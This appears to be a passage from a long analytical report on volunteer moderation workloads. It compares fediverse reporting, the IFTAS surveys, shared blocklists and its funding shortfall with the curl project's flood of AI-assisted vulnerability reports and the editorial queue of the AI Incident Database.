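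If Oak's moderators do nothing, Elm's can still delete Ben's account, as long as Ana forwarded the report to them. Only Ben's home server can delete his account, so Fedi.Tips' *Reporting problematic content or nasty behaviour to moderators on the Fediverse* usually recommends forwarding, except when the other server is abusive. If neither team acts, Ana can block Ben or all of Elm for herself.

Oak's moderators could not forward a report that Ana had kept local, so they had to file a new one. If Ben had shown the post only to his followers, they could not do that either, because they could open the post only inside Ana's report. They would then have to email a screenshot to Elm.

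Mastodon did not show Ana whether anyone had opened her report or what they decided. Oak's moderators couldn't see Elm's queue either, so they didn't know whether Elm's moderators were investigating the report, had rejected it or had never looked at it. Each team could easily assume that the other was dealing with Ben, which is diffusion of responsibility between teams instead of individuals. Waiting also risked losing the evidence, because a post disappeared from the report 30 days after its author deleted it.

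### Workload and server size

Many servers have only one person to make these decisions. In *Will Admins Cope?*, Anaobi, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied 1,740 servers running Pleroma, a program similar to Mastodon, from December 2020 to October 2021. Among those that listed their administrators, 71.6% had just one. Over that period, posts grew by 60.3% and administrators by 35.6%, so posts per administrator rose by about 18%.

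Servers with more posts did not reliably have more administrators. Only 6.9% of servers gained an administrator, and many of those that gained the most were small. Post counts are a crude measure of moderation work, though, because a bot that posts the weather every ten minutes produces thousands of posts a month and probably no reports.

Administrators who restricted another server did so an average of 82.3 days after their own server first came into contact with it. The average was 19 days for Gab, a network well known for its far-right users, and 98.4 days for neckbeard.xyz, which was controversial but less famous.

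These delays are measured from first contact, when the other server may not have done anything wrong yet, so they can overstate reaction times. But the data cover only ten months and leave out servers that nobody ever restricted, so they miss the slowest cases.

Having moderators who are not also administrators may make a server more likely to act against other servers. Of the servers with such moderators, 62% had done so, compared with 30% of the rest. But only 29 servers had handed moderation entirely to somebody else, and administrators who appoint moderators probably already care more about moderation. Servers with dedicated moderators were also barely faster to act, taking 103 days on average compared with 111 days for those without.

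Anaobi and colleagues also built WatchGen, a program that predicts which servers administrators will restrict. When it was trained on data from all the servers, 88% of its warnings were correct and it found 68% of the restricted servers, for a combined score of 0.77 out of 1. When each server trained its own version on only the data it could see, the average score was 0.55. The two tests weren't identical. Still, pooling data probably helps, especially for small servers, though somebody would have to manage the pooled data.

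### Burnout among fediverse moderators

IFTAS (Independent Federated Trust and Safety), a US non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, has surveyed them every year since 2023. Its 2024 survey covered 183 services with 4.3 million accounts (IFTAS, 2024). Its *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026) covers 184 services with 7.0 million accounts, about 42% of all known accounts in the fediverse.

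Far fewer people answered. In 2025, only 110 described their role, and 29 of them served as administrator, moderator, community manager and legal officer at once. About one in five respondents reported trauma or burnout, the same share as in 2023 and 2024. With around 110 respondents, sampling error alone means the true share could be from 13% to 27%.

The respondents were not a random sample either. IFTAS's *The 2025 Fediverse Needs Assessment is Open* (2025) invited anyone who moderated an online community, made every question optional and offered $20 each to fifty respondents drawn at random. Exhausted moderators may have skipped the survey, or they may have been more eager to complain. Moderators who had already quit are mostly missing, so the figure could stay at 20% even if many moderators were burning out, quitting and being replaced.

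The same report counted one moderator for every 3,500 active accounts, compared with one for every 1,200 a year earlier. IFTAS acknowledges that the change may partly reflect which servers took part. Nearly half of respondents hosted fewer than 100 accounts, so a few very large servers can change the average without affecting most moderators.

The shortage of people who can step in is a better-founded concern. IFTAS's *Behind the Numbers* reports that more than half of respondents moderated alone or in a very small team. One wrote, "There is no backup. If I disappear for a week, everything piles up". The share of moderators who were new to the work fell from 18.4% to 8.6% in a year, although here too the sample may have changed. The decline, if real, resembles Wikipedia's shortage of new administrators.

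### How servers share blocklists

A moderator who works alone can save time by copying other people's decisions. A shared blocklist is a file of servers that its compilers recommend blocking. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, compared five popular lists and interviewed 12 people, all but one of them Mastodon moderators. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied flagging.)

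| List | How a server gets onto it |
|---|---|
| Seirdy Tier-0 | At least 15 of 27 source lists block it |
| FediNuke | It is among the most severe or notorious cases on Tier-0, with documented evidence |
| Garden Fence | The server sunny.garden and others block it, and the compilers review it by hand |
| CARIAD | At least 51% of a group of large servers block it, or it is on IFTAS's own list |
| Do Not Interact | IFTAS reviews it and labels the harm |

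The Tier-0 and Garden Fence blocklists draw partly on undisclosed sources, and most servers don't publish their own blocklists. Of 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users, 364 (20%) published theirs, and only 169 of those gave reasons. About 45% of servers with at least 1,000 users published their blocklists, compared with 14% of those with 10 to 24.

Moderators adopt shared blocklists mainly to prevent trouble and save work. One who ran a small server told Zhang and colleagues that the team didn't have time to look for bad servers. Another expected to block the same servers eventually without a list, but only after those servers' users had harassed people and set off a wave of reports. Blocklists are especially useful to new administrators, who don't yet know which servers have a bad reputation.

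Others preferred to decide for themselves. One didn't want to use someone else's moral judgement to block an entire community. Another feared that mass complaints would get queer users' servers listed, as already happens to individual accounts on commercial platforms. Servers also have different purposes, so adult content that is welcome on one may be unsuitable for another that people use for work.

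IFTAS lists many of CARIAD's weaknesses in its policy. The sources are mostly big servers in North America, Western Europe and Southeast Asia, and IFTAS warns that the list reflects white and global north views. The list does not protect LGBTQ people or ethnic minorities, and IFTAS tells administrators to use it only as a starting point. Large servers also lose little by blocking a tiny one, so they may block small servers too readily.

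### How a mistake spreads

Agreement among servers is good evidence only if they decided independently. Suppose a blocklist uses 20 source servers and includes any server that more than half of them block. Hackers fill a small server with spam, and six of the 20 block it. Five more copy their decision without checking, which brings the total to 11. The small server goes on the blocklist, and the other nine sources import the list.

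All 20 now block the small server, although only six ever looked at it. Its administrator removes the spam, and the six lift their blocks. The other 14 still block the server. They make up 70% of the sources, so it stays on the list, even though the original decision was correct and nobody acted in bad faith.

IFTAS anticipates this loop in its policy and says it would monitor the problem and act if necessary. It also reviews each new entry by hand. When it wrote the policy, more than half of the sources agreed on fewer than 10% of the blocks it had observed, so they were not all copying one another. Zhang and colleagues found that moderators worry about wrongly listed servers, but did not measure how many there are.

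The administrator of a listed server can appeal, but has to find out about the listing first, and Mastodon doesn't notify a server when another blocks it. To appeal a CARIAD listing, the administrator has to email IFTAS in English from an address at the server's own domain, with evidence of having fixed the problem. IFTAS charges nothing and aims to deal with requests within about three working days. This process works well for the hacked server, but less well for one that never did anything wrong, because its administrator has no fix to show.

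Winning the appeal may not end the blocks. Administrators who subscribe through a suitable tool can receive the removal automatically, but those who imported the file by hand have to remove the entry themselves. One moderator in the study considered a mistaken block a temporary loss of communication, far less risky than letting harassment through. That may be true for the server that blocks, but the harm could be much greater for a small server that loses most of its connections at once.

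### IFTAS runs out of money

IFTAS tried to provide services that most volunteers could not afford. It started with $400,000 from the Open Society Foundation and private donors, plus $60,000 in donated services, according to its *Supporting Trust and Safety in the Fediverse*. It built CARIAD and FediCheck, a tool that applied blocklists automatically. It also opened a forum for moderators and paid for online security help for those at risk of harassment.

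IFTAS's most ambitious project was the Content Classification Service, which helped servers detect child sexual abuse material and report it to the authorities. This is hard for a volunteer to do alone, because it requires specialised technology, legal advice and people to check what the system finds. One moderator had told IFTAS that seeing such material "nearly broke me".

IFTAS planned a budget of $1.2 million for 2025, rising to $1.9 million by 2027. It hoped that companies and foundations would support it for three years while it found a lasting source of income. Early in 2025, IFTAS's *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work* reported that its fundraising in 2024 had brought in just under $10,000, less than 1% of the 2025 budget. Regular donations came to about $400 a month, or $4,800 a year, while the technology for the detection service alone cost over $60,000 a year.

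The director, Jaz-Michael King, had never taken a salary from IFTAS. King wrote that everyone considered the work vital but outside their funding goals. IFTAS did no research for its own sake and did not focus on one group or one kind of harm, and few foundations want to pay the routine bills of a general service. IFTAS had applied for another $300,000 in grants but needed matching money to use them properly.

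In March 2025, IFTAS (2025) discontinued the security help, a practice server for moderators, a labelling project for the social network Bluesky, FediCheck and the abuse scanner. It published FediCheck's code for others to use. The scanner had been in use for 12 weeks, according to IFTAS's *Real Change from Real Answers* (2025), and still existed, but there was no money to run it. The newsletter Fediverse Report called the closures a double blow, because servers lost both practical help and an organisation that was bringing them together.

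After the closures, IFTAS announced in *Staying the Course* that it had enough money for at least a year. It still closed its forum on 30 October 2025. Several hundred moderators had signed up, but few stayed active, and IFTAS concluded that smaller groups might suit them better. More money would not necessarily have saved the forum.

By January 2026, IFTAS was "critically underfunded", and its one full-time worker was unpaid. It still publishes blocklists and security alerts, maintains a library of guidance, runs private chat groups and carries out its survey. In July 2026 it announced that the web service for CARIAD was broken and would close. IFTAS's *Deprecation Notice CARIAD Domain Observatory Transition* (2026) directs administrators to downloadable files instead, including versions of CARIAD for 51%, 66% and 80% agreement.

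### Who should pay

The bill was small for a network of this size. If 7.0 million accounts are 42% of the total, the network has about 16.8 million accounts, and $1.2 million comes to about 7 cents for each. Many accounts are inactive, but if the rest of the network is as active as the servers in the 2025 survey, the bill is still about 50 cents a year for each active account.

IFTAS has no power to charge servers those 50 cents, and a server that refuses to pay can still import a free blocklist and benefit when other servers remove abusive accounts. Administrators therefore face something like the volunteer's dilemma, except that the contribution is money instead of the effort of reporting.

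Many administrators are also short of money. Those who shared their accounts with IFTAS in 2025 raised a combined $13,933 a month against fixed costs of $21,402, so they had to find about a third of the money elsewhere. Subsidising a common service would have widened the shortfall.

In April 2026, Mastodon, the organisation that develops the software, announced that the German government's Sovereign Tech Agency would fund some of the missing tools under a €614,000 agreement. According to Mastodon's *Sovereign Tech Agency funding*, the work includes a way for servers to subscribe to shared blocklists, due by the end of 2026. Administrators will be able to apply a list automatically or review its entries as suggestions.

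Connected Places' *Run down windows* explains that Mastodon will use FIRES, a protocol for sharing moderation decisions that the engineer Emelia Smith developed with a separate grant. Smith had also been the technical lead at IFTAS, so some of its expertise remained after its services closed. A second project will let servers scan posts for spam and illegal material, either with their own tools or through a shared service. Mastodon plans to start it in late 2026 and finish by mid-2027. It has set aside €90,000 for other fediverse projects that adopt this system or a similar one for sharing media storage.

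Mastodon's *Trunk & Tidbits, April 2026* described the blocklist work as under way. Mastodon (2026) released version 4.7 in August with only technical improvements. A test version of 5.0 followed on 4 November with new tools for moderators and administrators, though the summary in Releasebot's *Mastodon Release Notes* (2026) does not mention shared blocklists by name.

The agreement pays for building these tools, but somebody will have to run them. Subscribing to a blocklist costs a server almost nothing once the software works, although people still have to compile the list. Scanning images requires computers to run every day, and IFTAS found that legal and review work made up a large part of its budget. Unless a host pays for this, small servers could have a well-designed scanner that they can't afford to use.

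Mastodon may have found paying customers in institutions. According to Fediverse Report, it now sells them hosting, support and optional moderation, and its first clients included three government agencies. This income could help maintain shared tools, but the contracts cover the institutions' own servers, not a volunteer's server with 80 members.

### A network of AI incident databases

Suppose the teams running five AI incident databases in different countries agree to exchange records. As in the earlier example, each team receives 100 new reports a week and has time to decide on 110. If every team reviewed every report, each would have 500 to decide on. If only one team decides on each report, the five teams can cover all 500 and have time left for 50 second opinions.

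The network could also send reports to the people best placed to judge them. A database with pharmacists among its volunteers should take the nurse's report about the painkiller dose, while another might take reports in Portuguese. The database she wrote to should still be responsible for answering her. It could forward the report without her name, as Mastodon does, and ask for confirmation that someone has taken the case. If no confirmation arrives within an hour, it should warn the pharmacy on its own. A common format, such as the one FLARE-AI proposes, would keep her description and category intact when the report is forwarded.

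The other databases could then copy the decision, but each copy should name the database that made it. Otherwise, five entries might look like five independent confirmations when only one person checked the dose. Second opinions should come from a different database.

Corrections have to reach every database that received the original record. If the nurse turns out to have misread the strength of the medicine and the dose was safe, the database that decided the case should send a withdrawal to the other four. In case a withdrawal gets lost, copies could also revert to "unconfirmed" if that database doesn't renew them every 90 days. The developer should be able to appeal once, to the database that made the decision, and argue either that the record was wrong from the start or that the fault has since been fixed.

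If one database closes, the others still have its records and can keep working, as fediverse servers did when IFTAS closed its services. But they may not have enough reviewers to take on its share of the reports. Four databases can decide only 440 reports a week, so if all 500 still arrive, the backlog grows by 60 a week. The databases should agree in advance which reports would wait and where they could find extra reviewers.

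All five databases would have to share some services, such as a tool that finds duplicate reports and secure storage for confidential ones. If these cost $60,000 a year, each database would owe $12,000. If two stopped paying, the other three would owe $20,000 each, and might well leave too. The databases should therefore obtain several years of funding before they depend on a shared service. They should also keep as much of the service as possible in files that each can download, because an old list of duplicates is still useful after its publisher closes. Confidential storage, however, needs someone to maintain and protect it every day.

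AI developers are one possible source of money, because one checked report is easier for them to handle than five versions of the same complaint. But a developer could threaten to stop paying when a database publishes something embarrassing. A multi-year contract that the developer can't cancel over a particular record would make that threat much weaker.

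## The curl project: when reports cost almost nothing to write

A moderator on Reddit or Mastodon can judge many reported posts within minutes. But checking a report of a software security flaw can take hours, and AI tools have made such reports very quick to write. The developers of curl have struggled with this imbalance for about two years, and Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, describes it in detail on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

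curl is a tool and code library that other software uses to send and fetch data over the internet. Stenberg estimates that it has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Anyone can report a suspected flaw, and a small security team decides whether it is real. In October 2026 the team had six members, all unpaid for this role, according to Stenberg's *The 2026 curl team* (2026). Stenberg works on curl full time, with income from support contracts, but some of the others may have only three hours a week for it.

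Someone on the team usually answers a new report within an hour, as Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Checking whether the claim is true takes a few hours to several days. If the flaw is confirmed, the team writes a fix and a public warning, and the flaw gets a CVE, an entry in an international catalogue of vulnerabilities. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimates that each report occupies three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total.

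### From false reports to too many good ones

From 2019 to January 2026, curl offered rewards for valid reports through HackerOne, a website for reporting vulnerabilities. A minor flaw earned about $500 and a serious one almost $5,000, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024). Reports rose from 86 in 2024 to 181 in 2025, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (2 January 2026), but the team confirmed a much smaller share of them.

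| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2024 | 477 | 15% |
| 2025 | 181 | Under 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | About 15–16% |

Stenberg called about a fifth of the reports in the first half of 2025 "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-written text. Most of the other reports were also invalid, though it was harder to tell whether AI had written them. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one report alleging a flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, a web protocol. It included convincing but fake output from a debugging program, and the function named as the cause did not exist. Stenberg admitted to spending far too long on it.

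The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, partly because the team could not publish rejected reports on GitHub.

Stenberg later wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that worthless reports had stopped being a problem and that the share of valid ones was back to its old level or higher. Almost every reporter now used AI, but the tools had become good at finding real faults. By late May, the team was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all day on them. To rest, the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports during July, and they felt relieved within days. When they reopened, they knew of no emergency caused by the pause, though an attack might take longer to come to light.

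In September, Luna Tong at Anthropic used the company's AI-based OSS Scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. A malicious server could have used it to run its own code on a victim's machine, but only under unusual conditions. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and released the next version two weeks early. This is a good reason not to reject reports just because AI helped write them, as Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop*.

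About ten reports a day arrived for several days in October, according to *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. The team responded by moving all low- and medium-severity reports to a public list, where anyone can help check them. OSS Scanner then sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were real but minor, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The last was backwards, and its proposed change would have created the flaw it described.

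The pace has since varied a lot. In one week in November, the team received eight reports and confirmed none, according to *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026. In the first week of December, OSS Scanner sent another 25 findings, which the team put off until after its next release. The team already had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities to announce, according to *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026.

### How many valid reports make a queue worth reading

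Suppose a report takes one minute to write and three hours to check, a checking time towards the lower end of Stenberg's range. A hundred reports then take 100 minutes to write and 300 hours of the team's time to check. If an hour of that time is worth $100, the checking costs $30,000. Checking the reports is worthwhile if the valid ones are together worth more than $30,000, so the break-even number of valid reports per hundred is $30,000 divided by the value of one valid report.

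| Value of a valid report | Valid reports needed per hundred |
|---|---|
| $500 (curl's reward for a minor flaw) | 60 |
| $1,220 (curl's average reward) | 25 |
| $5,000 (roughly its reward for a serious flaw) | 6 |
| $30,000 | 1 |

If 5% of reports are valid, as in 2025, each valid one would have to be worth at least $6,000; if 15% are valid, $2,000 would be enough. Both figures are above the average reward, but a reward is only what a sponsor paid the finder. Preventing an attack on software with thirty billion installations could be worth far more. However, many of the recent flaws require such an unusual combination of settings that they may never harm anyone, and a second report of a known flaw is worth almost nothing.

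Reports of ordinary bugs have some value too. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports described a real bug that was not a vulnerability. If 15 valid reports are worth $1,220 each, they cover $18,300 of the $30,000. The 43 reports of ordinary bugs would cover the rest if each were worth about $270.

Better reports reduce the checking time per valid report, but the total work can still increase. At three hours each, the 181 reports in 2025 would have taken 543 hours, or about 60 hours for each of the nine or so valid ones. One report a day takes 1,095 hours a year, about twice as much. If 15% are valid, that is only 20 hours for each valid report. Six people working three hours a week each would have 936 hours a year, so they could not keep up even if they wasted no time. The shortfall may be larger, because Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) says that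 higher-quality reports take longer to check.

The same slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Spending half an hour on each finding would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of fixing any faults.

### What remedies cost honest newcomers

A remedy that reduces the number of reports can also put off someone who has found a real flaw and never reported one before.

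| Remedy | Cost to an honest newcomer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing payment | The reward | Some people send bad reports for free |
| Requiring an example that the team can run | Time and technical skill | Some real faults are hard to recreate |
| Reputation scores | Less attention, for lack of a record | Bad reporters can open new accounts |
| Deposits | Money, and the trouble of paying | Refunds and disputes create more work |
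| Bans | None, unless the team makes a mistake | Bad reporters can open new accounts |
| AI-assisted sorting | None, unless the program wrongly rejects the report | AI often misjudges how serious a flaw is |

It is unclear how much removing payment helped curl. Reports became less frequent in February, but the project had also changed websites then, and by spring reports were more frequent than ever. Someone at Stenberg's talk in February said that their project had never offered rewards and had still seen a 600% increase. Ruby, Node and Rails, which did pay, saw no meaningful increase during 2025, according to HackerOne figures on daniel.haxx.se. Stenberg told etn.se, for *New problem*, that better tools were the main reason the quality of reports later rose. Other projects saw the same improvement, so ending the rewards was probably not the main cause.

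A deposit refunded for valid reports would have to be fairly large to deter people hoping for a reward. Someone with a 5% chance of earning $500 from a report would earn $25 on average. A $10 deposit would cost that person $9.50 on average, so the report would still be worth sending. The deposit would need to exceed about $26, which could be a lot for a student in a poor country. Stenberg rejected fees partly because they would keep out some people who had found real flaws, and partly because international payments are a nuisance to manage.

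Reputation scores are a poor fit for curl because most of its reports come from first-time reporters. Ghostty, a terminal program, uses a stricter form of reputation for code contributions, in which newcomers need someone to vouch for them first. That may work for people who want to join a project, but someone with one flaw to report has little reason to look for a sponsor.

Stenberg also tried asking reporters whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Bans did little because a banned person could return the next day under another name. Public shaming helped somewhat, but it could also frighten away beginners who make honest mistakes.

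An example that the team can run is more useful because it gives them something to test. In his guide for reporters, Stenberg asks for one, along with a short explanation in the reporter's own words. AI has made such examples much easier to produce, which helps newcomers but also means that requiring them does less to prevent a flood of reports. The examples show that the code misbehaves, but not whether the misbehaviour endangers anyone.

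AI-assisted sorting has the same limitation. OSS Scanner labelled 45 findings as vulnerabilities and was right about five, so a program like it should not decide which reports are urgent. It could still check whether a function exists or an example runs. Reporters can also do some of the sorting. According to *Daniel's week* of 25 September 2026, Aisle, a company that scans software with AI, sent curl 160 problems that it had marked as ordinary bugs. The team could work through them in any order, without a deadline.

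Handling minor flaws in public takes newcomers almost no effort. The maintainer of libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, had already decided in 2025 to treat security flaws like any other bug. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, urges other projects to follow curl's version of this policy. Attackers can also read the public list, so Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, limits the list to less serious flaws and accepts that users will face a little more risk. Each report still takes as much work, but more people can share it. More than 200 people had code accepted into curl in 2026, a record, although AI coding tools probably explain part of the increase.

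### When nobody can repeat the chatbot's answer

curl's team can run a reporter's example on its own computers. An AI incident database often has no equivalent, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and the developer may have updated the model since. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives the wrong painkiller dose in 2% of conversations. A volunteer who asks the question ten times has an 82% chance (0.98^10) of seeing only safe answers. It would take 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the error even once.

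A failed attempt to repeat the answer is therefore weak evidence that the nurse was wrong. A screenshot does little to show that she was right, because anyone can fake one in a minute. The people running the database should ask for proof that the conversation took place, such as a shared link or a time that the pharmacy can match with its records. Providing this proof should be optional at first, since a demanding form can drive away honest people, as the one for banned Reddit users may have done. The pharmacy has a reason to deny the error, so its failure to find the conversation should not close the case.

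The database should tolerate more false reports when the possible harm is greater. If checking a report takes half an hour and an hour is worth $100, each check costs $50. If a valid warning about a dangerous dose is worth $50,000, checking such reports breaks even when one in 1,000 is valid. A valid complaint about a rude answer is worth perhaps $100, so half of those complaints would need to be valid. The database could stop accepting minor complaints for a while when too many reports arrive, but people might then exaggerate the danger to get attention. When curl offered rewards, Stenberg complained that reporters labelled everything critical.

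A quick first check would help with this. The database's ten volunteers have 55 hours a week, enough for 110 decisions at half an hour each. If 100 fabricated reports arrive on top of the usual 100 and the volunteers take all 200 in random order, they will decide only about 55 of the usual ones. Spending five minutes on each report to weed out the fabricated ones would take almost 17 hours, leaving time for about 76 of the usual reports. If a program could do this first check reliably, the volunteers could decide all 100. Someone should still read a random sample of what the program rejects.

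The database could also limit how many reports one person can have awaiting a decision. curl allows each contributor only two open code changes at a time, whether or not they used AI. A limit of three reports would not affect the nurse, who has only one. A researcher with 160 findings could ask to send them as a batch, and the volunteers could check 20 at random before deciding how much time to give the rest.

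## The AI Incident Database: volunteer editors and their queue

curl's developers can test a report by running code. The editors of the AI Incident Database do not try to reproduce a fault. They check whether a public source, usually a news article, describes a harm that an AI system helped to cause. A small non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the database, which opened to the public in November 2020. By 21 September 2026, incident numbers on the AI Incident Database home page had reached 1,697. In July, the list of incident editors had two names on it.

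### From a link to a published incident

Anyone can send in a link or fill in a longer form. A "report" in the database is a source document, such as an article, a court filing or a regulator's notice, and not necessarily a message from someone who saw the problem. An "incident" is the editors' short account of one event, with every report about it attached. In May 2026 there were 6,173 reports, about four per incident, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk by Sean McGregor, who launched the database.

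Submissions wait in a queue until an editor picks them up. According to an older version of the AI Incident Database home page, editors process full submissions before bare links. This saves them time, because a full submission already contains the source's title, authors, dates and complete text. But it also puts experienced submitters ahead of a witness who has only a link.

The editor first searches for an existing incident about the same event. If there is none, the submission must pass five tests from the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The source must describe a specific event. The editor must be able to identify an AI system, and that system must have helped cause the harm, meaning that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. There must be actual harm or a credible near miss, and at least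 one source must support the essential facts. Under these rules, editors would probably treat different versions of the pharmacy chatbot case as follows.

| What the source describes | Likely decision |
|---|---|
| A toddler falls ill after the father follows the chatbot's advice | New incident |
| The nurse stops the father before he gives the dose | New incident, as a near miss |
| A regulator investigates the first case | Further report on the known incident |
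| The same chatbot causes another child's overdose | Variant of the known incident, or a new one |
| A tester gets a wrong dose that nobody relies on | Issue (a risk without an event) |
| The chatbot is offline for an afternoon | Neither |

The second case is a near miss because the nurse who intervened is independent of the chatbot. If the chatbot's own filter had blocked the dose, editors would usually not count the case.

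Even so, the nurse might have trouble getting her case into the database. The form asks for the web address of a source, and editors try to avoid screenshots they cannot trace. They prefer official documents and news stories, but they accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence. She would probably have to post the conversation publicly or persuade a journalist to write about it, and either could expose a child's medical details.

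For a new incident, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, then fills in the date, the developer, the company that used the system and the people harmed. Editors mark unproven claims with words such as "reportedly", because they record public allegations and do not rule on whether they are true. They may use AI tools, but before the incident goes online they must open the source to check any quotation, date or link the tools produce.

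### Who does the editing

The database once had more editors. The Responsible AI Collaborative (2022) advertised for its founding staff after a fivefold increase in funding. A year later, *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023) introduced four editors, two staff members and two volunteers. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *About* page still listed only one of the four as an incident editor, Daniel Atherton, who was one of the volunteers. The other incident editor on the page was McGregor, the executive director.

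The page does not state whether either of them receives a salary. Atherton, now the lead editor, also teaches English at Georgetown University, and McGregor has roles at several other organisations. In the May talk, McGregor named only Atherton as the editing team. The software may have firmer support, because its engineers are affiliated with the Digital Safety Research Institute, a separate organisation that helps the project.

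Atherton also submits most of the material. The same page credits him with 902 new incidents, about 56% of the total, and 3,336 reports, roughly half. Anonymous submitters account for 156 new incidents and Khoa Lam, a former editor, for 93. These figures show that the database depends much less on a crowd of contributors than its open submission form suggests. They do not show who first noticed an event, and some of Atherton's entries may have started with a tip from someone else.

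If Atherton left, the database would lose its main editor and its main submitter at once. It might also struggle to find a successor. Half of the active editors in 2023 had got the job by submitting many good reports, and if one editor now submits most reports, there are few such people to invite. Wikipedia has a similar shortage of new administrators, but far more volunteers to draw on. Mistakes are also more likely to go unnoticed when the same person finds a story, decides that it belongs in the database and writes the summary.

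### Submissions that fitted nowhere

By late 2022 the database had more than 300 incidents and a backlog of submissions that did not meet its criteria. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain why editors could not accept these submissions but were uncomfortable rejecting them.

The main example is a set of at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using facial recognition on Palestinians at checkpoints. None of the reports described a known case of mistaken identity, so the editors left them in the queue until one came to light. They could instead have treated the system itself as a violation of privacy and of the right to freedom from discrimination. But the case could still have failed the causation test, because the guards might have harmed people at the checkpoints even without the AI.

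McGregor and colleagues proposed a second category, the AI issue, for an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has detected. They borrowed the idea from computer security, which distinguishes flaws from incidents. Editors could then file the checkpoint reports as issues, but doing so does not by itself warn anyone who could prevent the harm.

If people had reported every mistaken identification, the checkpoints could also have produced more incidents than two or three editors could research. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed the variant, an incident with the same system and causes as a known one and similar harms. Editors can collect variants under the first incident, which takes much less work than researching each one.

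Both categories are still in the 2026 guide, but variants may save less labour than their inventors hoped. An editor has to know that two events involve the same system, and news stories often leave that out. Editors can also keep similar events apart when combining them would hide different people or places. In September 2026, the home page showed separate incidents about a police officer in Kansas and a former officer in California. Both men had used the same brand of number-plate reader to track women they knew. The two cases look like variants, but each has its own number.

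### Cases without clear edges

Editors still had to use judgement when applying the new categories. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents to find out what makes some of them hard to classify.

One difficulty for editors is determining when an incident began and ended. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when officials introduced the faulty parts of the system. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many of the children went into foster care. An editor has to choose whether to record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

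Popular products cause a similar problem. A story about an investigation into a dozen crashes of the same car model may not contain enough detail to tell the crashes apart. A chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of them in the same way, even if it is rarely wrong. In the May talk, McGregor warned that deliberate misuse of AI was "approaching an infinity".

Incident 348 concerns YouTube's recommendations, which allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. It isn't clear that any single viewer was harmed, but the editors listed the case because of the danger to society. Under the 2026 guide, a study that finds only a statistical pattern normally counts as an issue, so an editor might well decide the same case differently today. Anyone comparing incident counts across years should allow for such rule changes.

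The necessary facts are often missing. Outsiders rarely know which version of a model a company used, and the company itself may have kept no logs. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI, so the test of causation always involves a guess. Paeth and colleagues recommend recording this uncertainty. They describe a classification scheme in which annotators mark each technical cause as known or possible and copy out the supporting text. This takes care, and annotators had applied the scheme to only 188 incidents.

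### The queue since 2022

Editors are now publishing incidents faster. They added 108 between November 2025 and January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 between May and July (Atherton's August edition), an increase from about eight a week to eleven. From August to 21 September, they added between ten and eleven a week.

Those figures measure output, and the backlog could have grown at the same time. The database publishes its submission queue, but a list of waiting submissions cannot show how long earlier ones took or what share of them editors decided. Its *Apps and Summaries* page also links to a chart of "reporting lag", the time from an incident to the first published report about it, which reflects journalists' delays more than editors'.

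The database still seems to have a backlog of old incidents. In July 2026, its *About* page listed eight people at two universities who had collected "a large number of incidents that are pending ingestion". This notice may be out of date, because the page still described one of them as a member of OpenAI's board, which she left in 2023. The Kansas police case is better evidence, because editors added it in September 2026, almost four years after the October 2022 news story about it. Whether somebody had submitted it years earlier or an editor had just found it, editors were still filling gaps from 2022.

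In *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026), the database's founder wrote that its budget had always been tight and that its costs were now rising. The database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, and in December their traffic exceeded what its servers could handle for free. McGregor considers charitable grants a poor fit for routine maintenance, and IFTAS found much the same on the fediverse. The plan is to find sponsors among companies that help others manage AI risks and comply with rules.

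These companies use the database's data, so they have a good reason to keep it running. But McGregor also offers them "direct input" into its development. As with money from developers, the safeguard is to give sponsors no say over which incidents go in.

### More news than witnesses

In 2022, most reports in the database came from the popular press, according to McGregor and colleagues, and the 2026 guide still favours published sources. According to the AI Incident Database's history, part of the early collection came from Google searches in which people opened promising links from the first three pages of results. No good figure exists for the share of reports that comes directly from witnesses, but it is probably small because a journalist, court or regulator usually needs to take up a witness's account first.

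One patient in Australia managed this. After a medical appointment, she found that an AI note-taking program had falsely recorded her as using psychedelic mushrooms. The national broadcaster ran a story in August 2026, and the database listed the case about five weeks later. If no journalist had been interested, she would have been in much the same position as the nurse.

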